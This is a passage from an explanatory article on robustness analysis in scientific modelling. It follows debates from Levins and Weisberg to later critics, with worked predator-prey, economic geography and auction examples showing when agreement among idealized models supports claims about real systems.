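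Dethier's formula is a theorem, so it holds regardless of these differences, but they do affect the probabilities that go into it. A radar gun has a factor of, say, nine because it would probably have shown a different number if the object had been moving at a different speed. If a model would have given the same result whether or not the claim was true, and the modeller has no evidence linking its assumptions to the target, its factor is one, and agreement among three such models leaves the odds unchanged.

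### When a model's output tracks its target

A model's output can track its target as an instrument reading does only if the target has influenced the model. In one of Dethier's examples, astronomers use a model of the solar system to date historical eclipses. They put in measured positions and speeds, so if the Moon had been on a different orbit, they would have put in different numbers and obtained different dates. Schelling's checkerboard has no such connection with any particular city, and would show the same clusters even if that city were perfectly integrated. A researcher who has surveyed a city's residents and found the preferences that Schelling assumed can use his model to draw a conclusion about that city, but only because the survey connects the model to it.

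The model must also be adequate for the question. A good record is evidence of this only if it includes both cases where the right answer was yes and cases where it was no. Suppose a model predicts segregation everywhere and is tested on 20 cities, 18 of them segregated. It is right about 18 cities, but it would predict segregation in the next city whether or not there was any, so its factor is one. A model that was right about nine of ten segregated cities and nine of ten integrated ones would have a factor of about nine.

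Even then, multiplying the factors of several models requires checking that their errors are unrelated. Three models of the solar system that use the same measured orbits could share an error, as could Avery's six tests on one purified substance. Bycroft (2010), in *Going Outside the Model*, argues that independence was Orzack and Sober's real concern and that replies to them have neglected it. He draws on experimental science to describe a fallible form of robustness analysis that can confirm models' results, but he expects it to be of limited use, with fishery biology as his example.

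### Borrowed strength

Woodward warned against the "uncritical transfer" of reasons that support one kind of robustness to another kind. The usual mistake is to treat agreeing derivations as evidence as strong as agreeing measurements. Some definitions of robustness make this mistake easy, such as that of William Wimsatt, who extended Levins's idea beyond models. He counted things as robust if they are detectable, measurable or derivable in several independent ways. By that definition, a quantity that Perrin measured and a theorem that Levins derived are robust in the same sense.

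The mistake often shows in an author's wording. The author may write that several models "detect" or "independently confirm" an effect, or that it would be an extraordinary coincidence if they were all wrong, sometimes with Perrin as the only supporting example. A reader can then check whether the author says which observations went into each model and estimates how often such a model yields the result when it is false of the target. If the author gives only the number of models and the variety of their assumptions, the argument supports at most a link between the models' shared core and the result.

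The same mistake can be hard to see in a calculation. If an author gives each of three models a 10 per cent chance of being wrong and concludes that the chance of all three being wrong is one in a thousand, she needs a source for the 10 per cent and a reason to think that the errors are unrelated. Dethier reports Wendy Parker's view that scientists cannot yet work out how strongly agreement among climate models supports their projections of the future climate. The models are too complex, their parts depend too much on one another, and modellers have already adjusted many of their parameters.

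## Finding what the models share: Weisberg's robust theorems

In his reply to Orzack and Sober, Weisberg treated agreement among models as the start of an inquiry. A modeller who finds that several models yield the same result still has to find the core that produces it, work out what that core represents in the system being modelled, and look for conditions under which it would fail to produce the result. This yields a conditional statement that Weisberg calls a robust theorem: other things equal, if the core is present, the result occurs.

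### Two models of predators and prey

Weisberg's example concerns a pesticide that kills both a prey species and its predators. Let *V* be the number of prey and *P* the number of predators. In the simplest model,

d*V*/d*t* = *rV* − *aVP* − *eV*

d*P*/d*t* = *abVP* − *mP* − *eP*

Prey multiply at rate *r* when there are no predators or pesticide, and predators die at rate *m*. The capture rate is *a*, each captured prey supports *b* new predators, and the pesticide kills both species at rate *e*. Both populations hold steady when there are (*m* + *e*)/(*ab*) prey and (*r* − *e*)/*a* predators.

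The second model adds crowding. The prey's growth term becomes *rV*(1 − *V*/*K*), where *K* is the number of prey that the environment can support. With *r* at 1, *m* at 0.5, *a* at 0.1, *b* at 0.5 and *K* at 100, raising *e* from 0 to 0.2 has these effects on the equilibrium:

| Model | Predators | Prey |
|---|---|---|
| Without crowding | 10 → 8 | 10 → 14 |
| With crowding | 9 → 6.6 | 10 → 14 |

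Without crowding, the populations keep cycling, and these numbers are their averages over a cycle. With crowding, they settle at the equilibrium. Either way, the pesticide leaves more prey and fewer predators, an effect ecologists call the Volterra principle.

### From agreement to a theorem

Weisberg next looks for the structure behind the agreement. In both models, the predator population holds steady only if each predator catches enough prey to make up for deaths, so the number of prey depends on how fast predators die. The prey population holds steady only if predators eat prey as fast as they multiply, so the number of predators depends on how fast prey grow. A pesticide raises the number of prey the predators need and lowers the number of predators the prey can feed. This argument works whether or not a model includes crowding.

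The modeller then gives this mathematics an empirical reading, in which *V* and *P* stand for real animals and *e* for deaths from a real chemical. The resulting theorem is that, other things equal, if the growth rate of the prey mostly controls the abundance of predators, and the death rate of the predators mostly controls the abundance of prey, then a general pesticide will increase the prey and decrease the predators. The theorem isn't about any particular species, and it doesn't imply that any real population has this structure.

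Finally, she looks for conditions that break the link between core and result, such as a strong enough dose of pesticide. In the model with crowding, the predators die out once *e* reaches 0.75, and beyond that more pesticide only kills more prey. At 0.9 the prey are back to 10, their number without pesticide, and any higher dose leaves fewer. The "other things equal" clause covers such cases. Weisberg suggested that modellers might eventually replace it by stating the specific conditions that defeat the theorem. Until they do, the clause makes the theorem safer but less informative, because the theorem's defenders can blame any failure on something that was not equal.

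Weisberg also examined a third model, in which a predator can eat only a limited amount, and reported the same effect. *The Volterra Principle Generalized* (2017) shows that one general model covers all three. It allows any function for the prey's growth per head, *h*(*V*), that never rises with the number of prey, *V*, and any function for each predator's catch, *p*(*V*), that does rise with it. At equilibrium, the number of predators per prey animal is (*h*(*V*) − *e*)/*p*(*V*), where *e* is the kill rate. Under a pesticide, predators need a larger catch to replace their dead, so there must be more prey. Then *h*(*V*) is no higher than before, while *e* and *p*(*V*) are both higher, so the ratio falls.

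This proof covers infinitely many models, whereas the agreement of three could only suggest that something in them was responsible for the result. It also shows that the three are not independent, because they are special cases of one model. Like Weisberg's own derivations, the theorem is about the ratio of predators to prey. A claim about this ratio is weaker than the claim in his robust theorem, because the ratio can also fall when both populations grow.

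The article also identifies a gap in the empirical reading. In the third model, the populations can cycle forever, and their averages need not match the equilibrium. Suppose a predator can eat at most 2 prey per unit of time, and the other values are the same as in the model with crowding. The pesticide then moves the equilibrium from 11.9 predators and 13.9 prey to 9.6 predators and 24.1 prey, as the theorem requires. But the populations never settle at equilibrium, with or without the pesticide, and in both cases the average number of prey over a cycle is higher than the equilibrium number. An ecologist would therefore have to calculate the averages to know what the pesticide does to the populations.

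Sometimes the common structure is harder to find because the models are of different kinds. Weisberg and Reisman (2008), in *The Robust Volterra Principle*, distinguished changes to a model's parameters, to its causal structure and to the way it represents the target. To test the last kind, they replaced the equations with computer simulations that track individual animals, and found that the principle still held. No single set of equations covers both kinds of model, so the modeller has to judge whether they have the same structure. Weisberg admits that such judgements sometimes rest on experience instead of proof. They can also be wrong. Weisberg and Reisman took the common structure to be that more predators mean fewer prey and more prey mean more predators, but the principle fails in a variant with this feature.

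### Low-level confirmation

Orzack and Sober accused Levins of confirming claims about the world without observing it. If the charge applies to Weisberg's procedure, it applies at the step where the modeller turns a theorem about equations into a claim about animals. Weisberg answers that observation has already justified this step. He calls the justification low-level confirmation, meaning scientists' grounds for believing that a certain kind of mathematics can adequately represent a certain kind of phenomenon. At a minimum, scientists have used that mathematics to make correct predictions. Mathematicians may also have studied explicitly what it can represent.

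Weisberg gives the example of a biologist who watches a population for 20 generations and finds that it grows logistically, which means that growth slows as the population approaches a ceiling. She might predict that it will keep growing this way, which is reasonable but risky. A much safer claim is that if the population is growing logistically, the logistic model will continue to predict its size accurately. Biologists rarely state this conditional, but they rely on it whenever they use the model. Weisberg thinks that robust theorems get their support in the same way. Ecologists are confident that coupled differential equations can represent ecological relationships, so when they find that a result depends on a structure in the equations, they can treat the dependence as causal.

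The comparison makes robust theorems look safer than they are. Saying that a population is growing logistically describes nearly everything about how its size changes, and so leaves out little that could matter, whereas the condition in a robust theorem describes only part of a system. A lake could meet the condition in the Volterra principle and also contain a second predator, or prey that migrate, and we cannot tell from past success with differential equations whether these would matter.

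Low-level confirmation also doesn't help to tell good results from bad ones. The simple predator–prey model implies both the Volterra principle and endless cycles, and the same mathematics underlies both. Weisberg says only that "most" consequences of such models are true of the systems they describe. An ecologist learns to distrust the cycles by adding crowding to the model and seeing them disappear.

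Weisberg claims that robustness analysis does not itself confirm robust theorems, but only identifies hypotheses that low-level confirmation supports. He also claims that robust theorems are likely to be true. These claims are compatible, since a procedure can identify well-supported hypotheses without itself supporting them. But comparing models does more than identify hypotheses, because it gives the ecologist a reason to trust the link between the core and the pesticide effect more than the link between the core and cycles.

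"Likely to be true" is also a strong phrase. In Maher's terms it is a claim of absolute confirmation, whereas Weisberg says in his abstract only that robust theorems "have a degree of confirmation". The weaker wording fits his argument better. Even if a robust theorem is likely to be true, it is a conditional, so someone can be sure of the Volterra principle without knowing whether spraying a particular orchard will increase its pests.

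### Whether variety shows that the target has the core

To apply the theorem to the orchard, an ecologist has to know whether the core is present and whether anything interferes. Weisberg thinks observation is the best way to find out, but he notes that modellers usually turn to robustness analysis when data are hard to get. He therefore proposes checking whether a sufficiently heterogeneous set of models of the phenomenon all have the common structure. If they do, he writes, it is "very likely" that the real phenomenon has a corresponding causal structure.

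This is the weakest step in his reply. All the predator–prey models share a common structure because modellers put it there. If ecologists wrote a hundred more models with that structure, varying the assumptions about crowding and appetite, the structure would be no more likely to exist in the orchard. The models would be the same even if pest numbers there depended mainly on the weather.

On a more charitable reading, Weisberg may mean models fitted to many real systems, since he says that the set of models should cover a heterogeneous set of situations. If ecologists had studied 30 varied pairs of predators and prey and found the core in all of them, they would have good reason to expect it in a similar pair. But this would be ordinary induction from observed cases. The evidence would come from the fieldwork that established the core in each pair, and it would be just as good if nobody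 had derived the Volterra principle from the models.

Weisberg also thinks that variety allows the reverse inference, from observing the robust result in a real system to concluding that the core is probably there and producing it. This inference is stronger the less often the result occurs without the core. Suppose that half of all similar systems have the core, and that those with the core always show the result. If 60 per cent of the others show it too, observing it raises the probability of the core only from 0.5 to 0.625. If only 5 per cent of the others show it, the probability rises to about 0.95. To tell these cases apart, a modeller needs models without the core or observations of systems that lack it, because models that all contain the core, however varied, can't show how often the result occurs without it.

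### Where the empirical premise has gone

Weisberg's reply escapes Orzack and Sober's three cases because we can establish a robust theorem, which links the models' shared core to a result, without knowing that one of the models is true. Every predator–prey model is false in some respect, for instance because it allows fractions of an animal, but the general proof is still valid.

To get from the theorem to the result, however, a modeller must, as Weisberg himself says, argue that the common structure occurs in the target and show that no other cause pre-empts it. Orzack and Sober required knowledge that at least one model is true, rather than just the part the models share. In both cases, the knowledge has to come from somewhere other than the models' agreement.

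But the new premise is much easier to satisfy, because the core can be true even if every model is false. Comparing models also reduces the number of things that could interfere. Suppose an ecologist thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the core holds in her orchard, a 90 per cent chance that the pests are crowded, and a 70 per cent chance that nothing else interferes. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the three are independent. If she knows the Volterra principle only for uncrowded prey, the probability of the result is at least 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.7, or about 0.06. Once she learns that crowding doesn't matter, the minimum rises to 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. The true probability could be higher in either case, because the pests might increase for some other reason.

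The second model makes a large difference here, but only because she already has grounds for the 0.8 and the 0.7. Orzack and Sober are therefore still right to demand evidence about the target, but their objection no longer shows that comparing false models is pointless.

### Houkes and Vaesen on model families

Robustness analysis begins with a choice of which models to compare. *Robust!* (Houkes and Vaesen, 2012) argues that much of what Weisberg credits to the analysis depends on this choice. Modellers compare members of a family, such as models built on the predator–prey equations, and what they can conclude depends on how credible the family was to begin with. Houkes and Vaesen write that robustness analysis "cannot confirm its own constraints".

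They illustrate this with weights that are connected by springs and slide on a frictionless surface. A physicist can vary the stiffness of the springs and find a behaviour that all the models share. Even if she then observes that behaviour in real weights, she has learned nothing about whether it was reasonable to ignore friction, because every model she compared ignored it.

Houkes and Vaesen therefore think that a robust theorem should begin with "for all systems represented by a model family". They also find low-level confirmation ambiguous. If it applies to differential equations in general, it gives no particular reason to use the predator–prey equations for an orchard. If it applies to the predator–prey equations, it supports the family before the analysis starts, and the analysis can't add to that support. And if it applies to each model separately, the modeller already has reason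 to trust each one, so she learns little more about them from their agreement.

The difficulty is easy to overlook in ecology, where everyone agrees that predators eat prey. Houkes and Vaesen show it more clearly with new technologies, whose spread some researchers describe with similar equations, treating technologies as competing species. In 1995, Saviotti and Mani found in simulations that when competition is strong, technologies disappear at least as fast as new ones arrive. The result held for a range of growth rates and strengths of competition. But technologies may also spread by word of mouth or disappear because they become obsolete, as other models describe. If mobile phone designs vanish quickly, competition may not be the cause, since these other models might also explain it. And if competition is strong but word of mouth also matters, the predicted disappearances may not happen.

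Their criticism refutes the idea that variety within a family of models shows that the target has the family's core. They recognize that it does less damage to the robust theorem. If the family is credible and its members differ a good deal, they allow that agreement can give some additional reason to believe a shared prediction. They suggest that Weisberg may have underestimated robustness analysis by assigning all the confirmation to the mathematical framework.

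Houkes and Vaesen are also sceptical about going outside the original family of models. Weisberg and Reisman built a simulation of individual animals in which at least one species always died out. They did not count this against the Volterra principle, but added a carrying capacity so that both species survived. Houkes and Vaesen conclude that the principle served as a design requirement for the new model, so the model's agreement could not support it. This goes slightly too far, because a simulation in which both species survive could still have responded to the pesticide in a way that contradicted the principle. But a modeller who revises a model until it can show a result should give its agreement less weight and report the versions that failed.

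### Validating the models

Weisberg's later work makes testing the empirical premise a separate step. In *Validating Idealized Models* (2018), he argues that scientists should ask whether an idealized model is similar enough to its target for a particular purpose, not whether it is true, since they know it isn't. The claim that a model is similar to its target to some degree can be true or false, and scientists can test it by observation. He calls this testing validation.

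To measure similarity, Weisberg compares the features that model and target share with those that only one of them has, giving more weight to features that matter for the study's purpose. The score is 1 if they share every relevant feature and 0 if they share none. His examples are two models of the beech forests that once covered much of central Europe, where patches at different stages of growth formed a mosaic. The simpler one, by Christian Wissel, is a flat grid. It reproduces the mosaic and the order in which species replace one another, but its trees have no height. Suppose only those three features are relevant. If the mosaic and the order of species each have a weight of 3 and height has a weight of 1, the model scores 6/7, or about 0.86. For a study of the canopy, with a weight of 3 on height and 1 on each of the others, it scores 0.4.

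Weisberg then divides the inference from model to world into three stages. Deriving a result supports the claim that, other things equal, it will occur in any target with the model's structures. Validating the model for a particular target supports the claim that, other things equal, the result will occur in that target. Robustness analysis shows how much the result depends on the model's peculiarities. If it depends on them very little, the modeller may cautiously drop the "other things equal" clause.

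This is clearer than the 2006 account, because variety among the models no longer has to show that the target has the core. Observing the target shows that, and robustness analysis addresses the worry that an idealization produced the result. But a high similarity score does not guarantee that the model is right about a new question. The second forest model, BEFORE, adds height and storms, and implies that a forest takes about a hundred years to recover from an extreme storm. Its builders considered it validated because it reproduced the mosaic and the local cycles of growth, neither of which they had written into its rules. They also varied 14 of its 16 parameters. A forester who trusts the hundred-year estimate has to assume that a model that gets those two patterns right also gets the speed of recovery right. She cannot use Wissel's model to check this, because it contains no storms.

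## Testing which assumptions produce the result

Modellers usually identify the core assumptions behind a result by replacing the others. They keep the assumptions they think are core, replace one auxiliary assumption with another, and check whether the result still follows. If it does, it did not need the assumption they removed. If it doesn't, they have found something the result depends on, which may not be on their list of core assumptions.

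### Substantial and tractability assumptions

How much a failed test matters depends on the kind of assumption the modeller replaced. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni distinguish three kinds in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (2010). Substantial assumptions describe the causes the modeller wants to make claims about, and she hopes they are true of the target. Galilean assumptions leave out another cause that she knows or presumes has an effect, as when an ecologist ignores crowding among prey. Tractability assumptions only make the mathematics manageable, and she hopes their falsity makes no difference. Modellers often can't tell what a more realistic version of a tractability assumption would be, so they tend to replace it with another that is false in a different way.

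Their main case is the core-periphery model, which Paul Krugman published in 1991 to explain why industry gathers in some regions and not others. The model has two identical regions. Half the farm workers live in each and cannot move, while factory workers can. Firms save money by producing on a large scale and pay to ship their goods. A region that gains firms becomes a bigger market, which attracts more firms and workers. But firms there also face more competition and have to pay to ship goods to the farm workers in the other region. In the model, industry gathers in one region when economies of scale are high, firms have a lot of market power and transport is cheap.

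Krugman avoided modelling a transport industry by assuming that part of every shipment melts on the way, like an iceberg. If a tenth of a cargo melts in each 100 kilometres, a firm has to send 1.11 units to deliver one unit 100 kilometres away, and 2.87 units to deliver one 1,000 kilometres away, so the loss is about 17 times as large at ten times the distance. In 2002, Gianmarco Ottaviano and two colleagues instead used transport costs that rise in a straight line. They also changed consumers' preferences so that a one per cent price rise no longer always reduces demand by the same percentage. Industry still gathered under the same conditions. Kuorikoski and colleagues take this as a sign that the result depends on the true assumption that goods are costly to ship, rather than the false assumption that they melt.

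The result did not hold under every change. Krugman's model leaves out the cost of shipping farm goods. When Ottaviano and Jacques-François Thisse added a high cost in 2004, cheap transport for manufactured goods no longer drew industry together. Kuorikoski and colleagues do not count this against the theorem, because free shipping of farm goods was a Galilean assumption and dropping it showed economists that a real cause matters. They worry about a failure only when a tractability assumption is responsible, because then the result may be an artefact of the mathematics.

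### A hidden driver in the predator–prey model

Some assumptions are easy to overlook because no term in the equations represents them. In all three of the predator–prey models that Weisberg compared, predators do each other no direct harm. Real predators may fight over territory or infect one another, and more of them die this way when there are many of them. An ecologist can represent this by adding a term to the predator equation of the simplest model:

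d*P*/d*t* = *abVP* − *mP* − *eP* − *cP*²

Here *c* is the amount that each additional predator adds to the death rate of every other. The prey equation stays as it was, so there are still (*r* − *e*)/*a* predators at equilibrium, but the number of prey is now (*m* + *e* + *cP*)/(*ab*). With the same values as before (*r* = 1, *m* = 0.5, *a* = 0.1, *b* = 0.5), raising the pesticide's kill rate *e* from 0 to 0.2 has these effects:

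| *c* | Predators | Prey |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 → 8 | 10 → 14 |
| 0.05 | 10 → 8 | 20 → 22 |
| 0.1 | 10 → 8 | 30 → 30 |
| 0.2 | 10 → 8 | 50 → 46 |

The pesticide adds *e* directly to the predators' death rate, but it also removes *e*/*a* predators, which reduces deaths from crowding by *ce*/*a* per head. If *c* is greater than *a*, this reduction is larger than *e*, so the surviving predators die at a lower rate than they did without the pesticide. They can then maintain their numbers on fewer prey, and the prey decline. The effect on the prey changes sign at *c* = *a*, where an extra predator raises the death rate of each of the other predators as much as it raises that of each of the prey.

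Whether this refutes Weisberg's theorem or only shows that the core is missing from the new model depends on what "death rate" means. His condition was that the death rate of the predators mostly controls the abundance of prey. If "death rate" covers every cause of death, the new model meets this condition for any value of *c*. But the prey decline when *c* is 0.2, so the theorem is false unless someone appeals to its "other things equal" clause. If "death rate" means only ordinary deaths, at rate *m*, the theorem seems not to be refuted, because the core is absent. When *c* is 0.2 and there is no pesticide, ordinary deaths account for only 10 of the 50 prey and crowding for the other 40.

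But the theorem can still fail under the narrower reading. With *m* at 2 and *c* at 0.12, ordinary deaths account for most of the prey, 40 of the 64, and the pesticide still reduces the prey to 63.2. The ecologist does better to replace the condition with the one from the algebra, that *c* is less than *a*, and to report that she added it after the test failed.

A weaker form of the principle still holds. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni's *Robustness analysis disclaimer* (2012) states it as a rise in the relative abundance of prey. The number of prey per predator rises for every value of *c*; when *c* is 0.2, it goes from 5 to 5.75. But a fruit grower cares how many pests she has, and the two forms have different implications for that number.

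Kuorikoski and colleagues observe that any failed test could mean either that the mathematics was producing the result or that the modeller has found a new hypothesis about a cause that matters in the system being modelled. They suggest deciding which by asking how much confidence the assumption deserved beforehand and whether it makes empirical sense for the result to depend on it. In this case the dependence makes empirical sense, since ecologists can check whether predators die faster where they are crowded.

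In *Robustness and idealization in models of cognitive labor*, Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) found a reversal of this kind when they tested Philip Kitcher's and Michael Strevens's models of how scientists divide their work among research projects. They weakened the models' idealizations in a series of simulations, and under certain conditions the outcomes were the opposite of the original ones.

### Why one replacement is not enough

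An ecologist who had tried only *c* = 0.05 would have seen the prey increase and might have concluded that crowding among predators makes no difference. Her test would have been sound for that value, but it would not have discharged the idealization, which requires showing that the result does not depend on the idealization at all.

This argument has the same logic as Levins's complete list, with two entries. Let *A* be the idealization. If the core with *A* implies *R*, and the core with not-*A* also implies *R*, then the core alone implies *R*, because *A* is either true or false. But not-*A* usually covers a whole range of possibilities. If *A* is the assumption that *c* is zero, not-*A* includes every positive value of *c*, not just 0.05. Similarly, linear transport costs are only one alternative to iceberg costs. When a modeller replaces *A* with another false assumption *B* and still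 derives *R*, she learns that *R* follows from the core together with "*A* or *B*". If both are false of the target, she cannot apply that theorem to it.

A more general assumption sometimes covers all the alternatives that matter. Kuorikoski and colleagues describe a model in which *Y* rises in proportion to *X*. If a modeller can prove the same result for any relationship in which *Y* rises with *X*, she knows the result doesn't depend on proportionality. The general version of the Volterra principle generalized the assumptions about the prey's growth and the predators' catch in this way. Kuorikoski and colleagues believe such proofs are rare. More often, economists can't list all the alternatives, and each time they replace an assumption and get the same result, they become only a little more confident in it.

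### The objection from undischarged idealizations

In *Buyer beware* (2011), Odenbaugh and Alexandrova argue that relative robustness, meaning robustness to only some of a model's idealizations, provides no confirmation, because any of the others could be producing the result. Confirmation would require absolute robustness, where for every questionable assumption the modeller finds a true one that yields the same result when combined with the model's core. Since modellers can rarely do this, Odenbaugh and Alexandrova conclude that robust theorems cannot specify causal mechanisms.

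They argue that a robust theorem is only a template for a causal claim, of the form "in a situation with certain characteristics, feature *F* causes behaviour *B*". It leaves open which characteristics are necessary and where such situations occur, so a scientist has to fill in the template for each case. If she sprays a real predator–prey system and sees the prey increase, she has a reason to believe the Volterra principle, but they point out that this reason does not come from robustness analysis. Odenbaugh makes a similar argument about whole theories in *True Lies* (2011). He argues that scientists are not justified in believing that an idealized theory is true until they have eliminated its idealizations, and that robustness analysis need not eliminate them.

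One of their examples is Henry Horn's model of how tree species succeed one another in a forest. Horn checked whether his result depended on the false assumption that a new tree immediately replaces each dead one, but not whether it depended on his other false assumptions.

Another example is the revenue equivalence theorem in economics, according to which different kinds of auction bring the seller the same revenue on average. Suppose two bidders have independent valuations of an item, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If the winner pays the other bidder's bid, both should bid their true valuations, and the seller receives the lower valuation, which averages 33.3. If the winner pays her own bid, both should bid half their valuations, and the seller receives half the higher valuation, which also averages 33.3. The equality holds under a range of assumptions but fails if the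 valuations are not independent.

Kuorikoski and colleagues answered both examples in their 2012 reply. They agree that one test is not enough to make Horn's result credible, but they argue that confidence grows gradually as many modellers vary many assumptions. In the auction example, economists know that revenue equivalence depends on an assumption that is often false. A replacement test reveals this dependence, and nobody who had run it would rely on the theorem where valuations are related. The examples therefore show that a result can pass several tests and still be false of the target, which Kuorikoski and colleagues never denied, but not that the tests are uninformative.

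### Discharge by partition

The objection leads back to the dilemma that Weisberg drew from Orzack and Sober's argument: agreement among false models confirms nothing, and a true model makes the others unnecessary. Fuller and Schulz (2021), in *Idealizations and Partitions*, try to escape this dilemma. They argue that the idealizations in a set of models sometimes cover the whole space of possibilities between them. The set then discharges the idealizations "holistically", even though no model in it is true.

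They use the example of ocean waves. A physicist may assume that the sea floor is at the same depth everywhere, which is false of any ocean. But if she knows the shallowest and deepest points, she can consider a model for every depth in between. A wave 100 metres long travels at about 12.5 metres per second whether the floor is at 100 metres, 6,000 metres, or any depth in between. The wave therefore travels at this speed wherever it is, although every one of the models is false of the ocean. She needs the whole range of models because a single calculation for 3,000 metres would not establish the wave's speed at 300.

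This reasoning is valid only if the models cover every possibility that matters. Real sea floors slope, but a set of models with flat floors includes no slopes, however many depths it covers. Fuller and Schulz accept that if changes in depth affect the result, a set of models with uniform depths is not a good partition. The physicist can dismiss the problem for a wave 100 metres long, because water deeper than 50 metres barely moves. She could not dismiss it for a tsunami with a wavelength of 200 kilometres, which travels at about 99 metres per second where the water is 1,000 metres deep and twice as fast where it is 4,000 metres deep.

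Besides a set of varied models, discharge by partition requires evidence about the range of the variable part and a reason to think that nothing outside the set makes a difference. Fuller and Schulz emphasize that evidence for the variable parts, and not just for the core, can give robustness analysis its power to confirm. Iceberg and straight-line transport costs fall well short of these requirements, because they are only two possible forms and nobody has described the full range. The ecologist is better placed, because if she can show that deaths from crowding follow the *cP*² term and that *c* is below 0.1, she has discharged the assumption that *c* is zero without measuring *c* exactly.

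### Whether a false model can describe a mechanism

Most idealizations do not allow such a partition, so the charge that robust theorems fail to specify mechanisms still needs an answer. In their 2012 reply, Kuorikoski and colleagues object that this charge sets a standard only reality itself could meet, since no modeller ever replaces every false assumption with a true one. By the same reasoning, a model with a slightly wrong value for the gravitational constant would not represent gravity at all. They also deny that each false assumption has a unique true counterpart. There may be no single correct formula for transport costs, for example, because these costs vary by place and over time. They write that robustness analysis is about "coping with unavoidable falsity rather than finding the truth".

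They are right that a model can represent a mechanism while being wrong about other things. But their gravitational example is too easy. The value they give is about 0.3 per cent too low, and a physicist can calculate how little that matters, whereas ecologists and economists usually cannot make such a calculation. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova can therefore stop requiring every assumption to be true and still ask how anyone knows that the remaining false ones are harmless. The question is fair because all three of Weisberg's models left out self-limiting predators.

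The two sides also agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Kuorikoski and colleagues accept that a modelling exercise without new data is not empirical confirmation, and that all the causal knowledge in a model comes from its substantial assumptions. For them, a model describes a mechanism if its structure roughly matches the causes that modellers expect to be at work, and passing a replacement test is not enough. They argue that the inference from those causes to a conclusion becomes more reliable as modellers find that it depends less on assumptions they already distrusted.

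Odenbaugh and Alexandrova also doubt that the replacements are independent of each other, because modellers draw them from a standard toolbox and may choose the ones that preserve the result. Kuorikoski and colleagues reply that only the distortions introduced by the assumptions have to be independent. Iceberg and linear transport costs both rise with distance, as real costs do, and the modeller only needs to lack a prior reason to expect melting and linearity to distort the result in the same way. They add that economists gain from showing that a rival's result is fragile, so a community of modellers is likely to try replacements that the result's author would not. They at least partly share the worry about assumptions that an entire field never questions.

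### Assumptions that resist replacement

The replacement test requires a modeller to change one assumption without changing anything else. Lisciandra (2017), in *Robustness Analysis and Tractability in Modeling*, argues that this is often impossible for the assumptions that most need testing. Modellers adopt a tractability assumption because the rest of the model won't work without it, so if they remove it they have to change other parts too.

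Lisciandra's first case is the assumption that a population can contain fractions of an animal, which lets ecologists use differential equations. Weisberg and Reisman's simulation dropped this assumption but changed so much else that, as Lisciandra points out, comparing the simulation with the equations does not isolate the assumption's effect.

Her second case is Krugman's iceberg assumption, that transport always costs the same fraction of a good's price. This removes the need for a transport industry in the model, and it also preserves the constant response of demand to price on which the rest of the model relies. She quotes the economist Philip McCann's view that direct comparisons with other kinds of transport cost are "almost impossible". Ottaviano and his colleagues did obtain the result without icebergs, but they changed consumers' preferences at the same time. Their work therefore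 shows that the result does not need both assumptions together, but not what would happen if only one of them changed.

A result can survive two simultaneous changes to a model even if one of them alone would have reversed it. In the predator–prey model with *c* at 0.2, a pesticide that kills both species at a rate of 0.2 reduces the prey from 50 to 46. If the ecologist also assumes that the pesticide kills predators at three times that rate, the prey rise from 50 to 54. Had she introduced crowding and the higher predator death rate together, she would have recorded that the result survived and missed that crowding alone reverses it. *Models Don't Decompose That Way* argues more generally that many idealized models distort their targets as wholes and cannot be neatly divided into an accurate core and harmless extras.

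The test remains possible where a modeller can change one assumption at a time, as Lisciandra acknowledges. In Schelling's model, for example, a researcher can change the neighbourhood size and keep everything else the same. When two models differ in many respects, their agreement does not show which assumptions the result depends on. It may still be informative, but it needs a different justification.

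She also separates the replacement test from de-idealization, in which a modeller replaces a false assumption with a more accurate one. The modeller should then believe the better model whether or not the earlier one agrees with it. Fuller (2025), in *Tractability assumptions and derivational robustness, a matchmade in heaven?*, uses this distinction to argue that tractability assumptions do not all call for the same treatment. Newton treated each planet as if it were alone with the sun because he lacked the mathematics for several planets at once. The obvious correction is to add the other planets, so trying other false assumptions would be pointless. The replacement test is useful when several alternatives are equally acceptable and none is known to be best, as may be true of transport costs. A modeller should therefore ask whether she can correct the assumption before she runs the test.

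### What a passed test licenses

Kuorikoski and colleagues, who defend the test, write that what modellers learn from it "concerns only the properties of the models". If a result still holds after a modeller replaces one assumption, she can conclude that it does not require that assumption, given everything she kept. If it holds across a partition, or she proves it generally, she can conclude that it follows from the core and the remaining assumptions in every case that the partition or proof covers. Both conclusions are about what the assumptions imply, so they would be true even if the core described nothing that exists.

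The ecologist has therefore proved that, in the self-limiting model, a pesticide that kills both species at the same rate increases the equilibrium number of prey as long as *c* is less than *a* and some predators survive. No discovery in an orchard could refute this, but the proof does not establish whether *c* is less than *a* among the predators in her own orchard. To find out, she would have to compare how fast they die where they are crowded and where they are few, and measure how many prey each one kills.

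## Ruling out other explanations of the agreement

When several models agree, it can seem that they could all be wrong only by a remarkable coincidence. Kuorikoski and colleagues took this argument from Wimsatt, who applied it to experiments, measurements and derivations. If each of *n* independent methods has a probability *p* of misleading scientists, the probability that they all do is *p*ⁿ.

Models can agree on a false result for reasons other than coincidence, such as a shared idealization or code that one programmer copied from another. A modeller therefore has to ask what besides the truth of the result could explain the agreement, and whether her models rule out those explanations.

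### The independence condition

Kuorikoski and colleagues recognized that the coincidence argument needs some form of independence. With measurements, we can ask whether one method's failure makes another's more likely. This question is harder to ask about derivations, because whether a result follows from certain assumptions is not a matter of chance. They therefore turned to what a modeller believes before she does the mathematics. If she supposes that the result *R* is correct, her probability that *R* follows from the core and one tractability assumption should be roughly independent of her probability that it follows from the core and a different one.

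In 2021, the philosopher Margherita Harris argued that this condition is not credible. Her reason, as Lehtinen explains in *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, was that the models share a core. A modeller who has derived *R* from that core and one auxiliary assumption should be more confident that *R* can be derived from the same core and a different auxiliary assumption.

Suppose she thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the core alone produces *R*, in which case every model with that core will yield it. Otherwise, each model has a 30 per cent chance of yielding *R*, independently of the others. She therefore starts by giving the second model a 58 per cent chance of yielding *R*, and she should raise this to 78 per cent once the first model yields it. The condition fails because it requires the probability to stay at 58 per cent.

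The title of Harris's article also mentions "false analogies and equivocations", and the word "independent" does change its meaning in these arguments. In the coincidence argument, it means that the methods' errors are unrelated. When modellers call a result independent of an assumption, they mean that they can derive it without that assumption. For example, industry may gather in one region in a model with either iceberg or linear transport costs. The result then requires neither assumption, but both could still distort it in the same direction. So deriving a result without a particular assumption doesn't show that the models' errors are unrelated.

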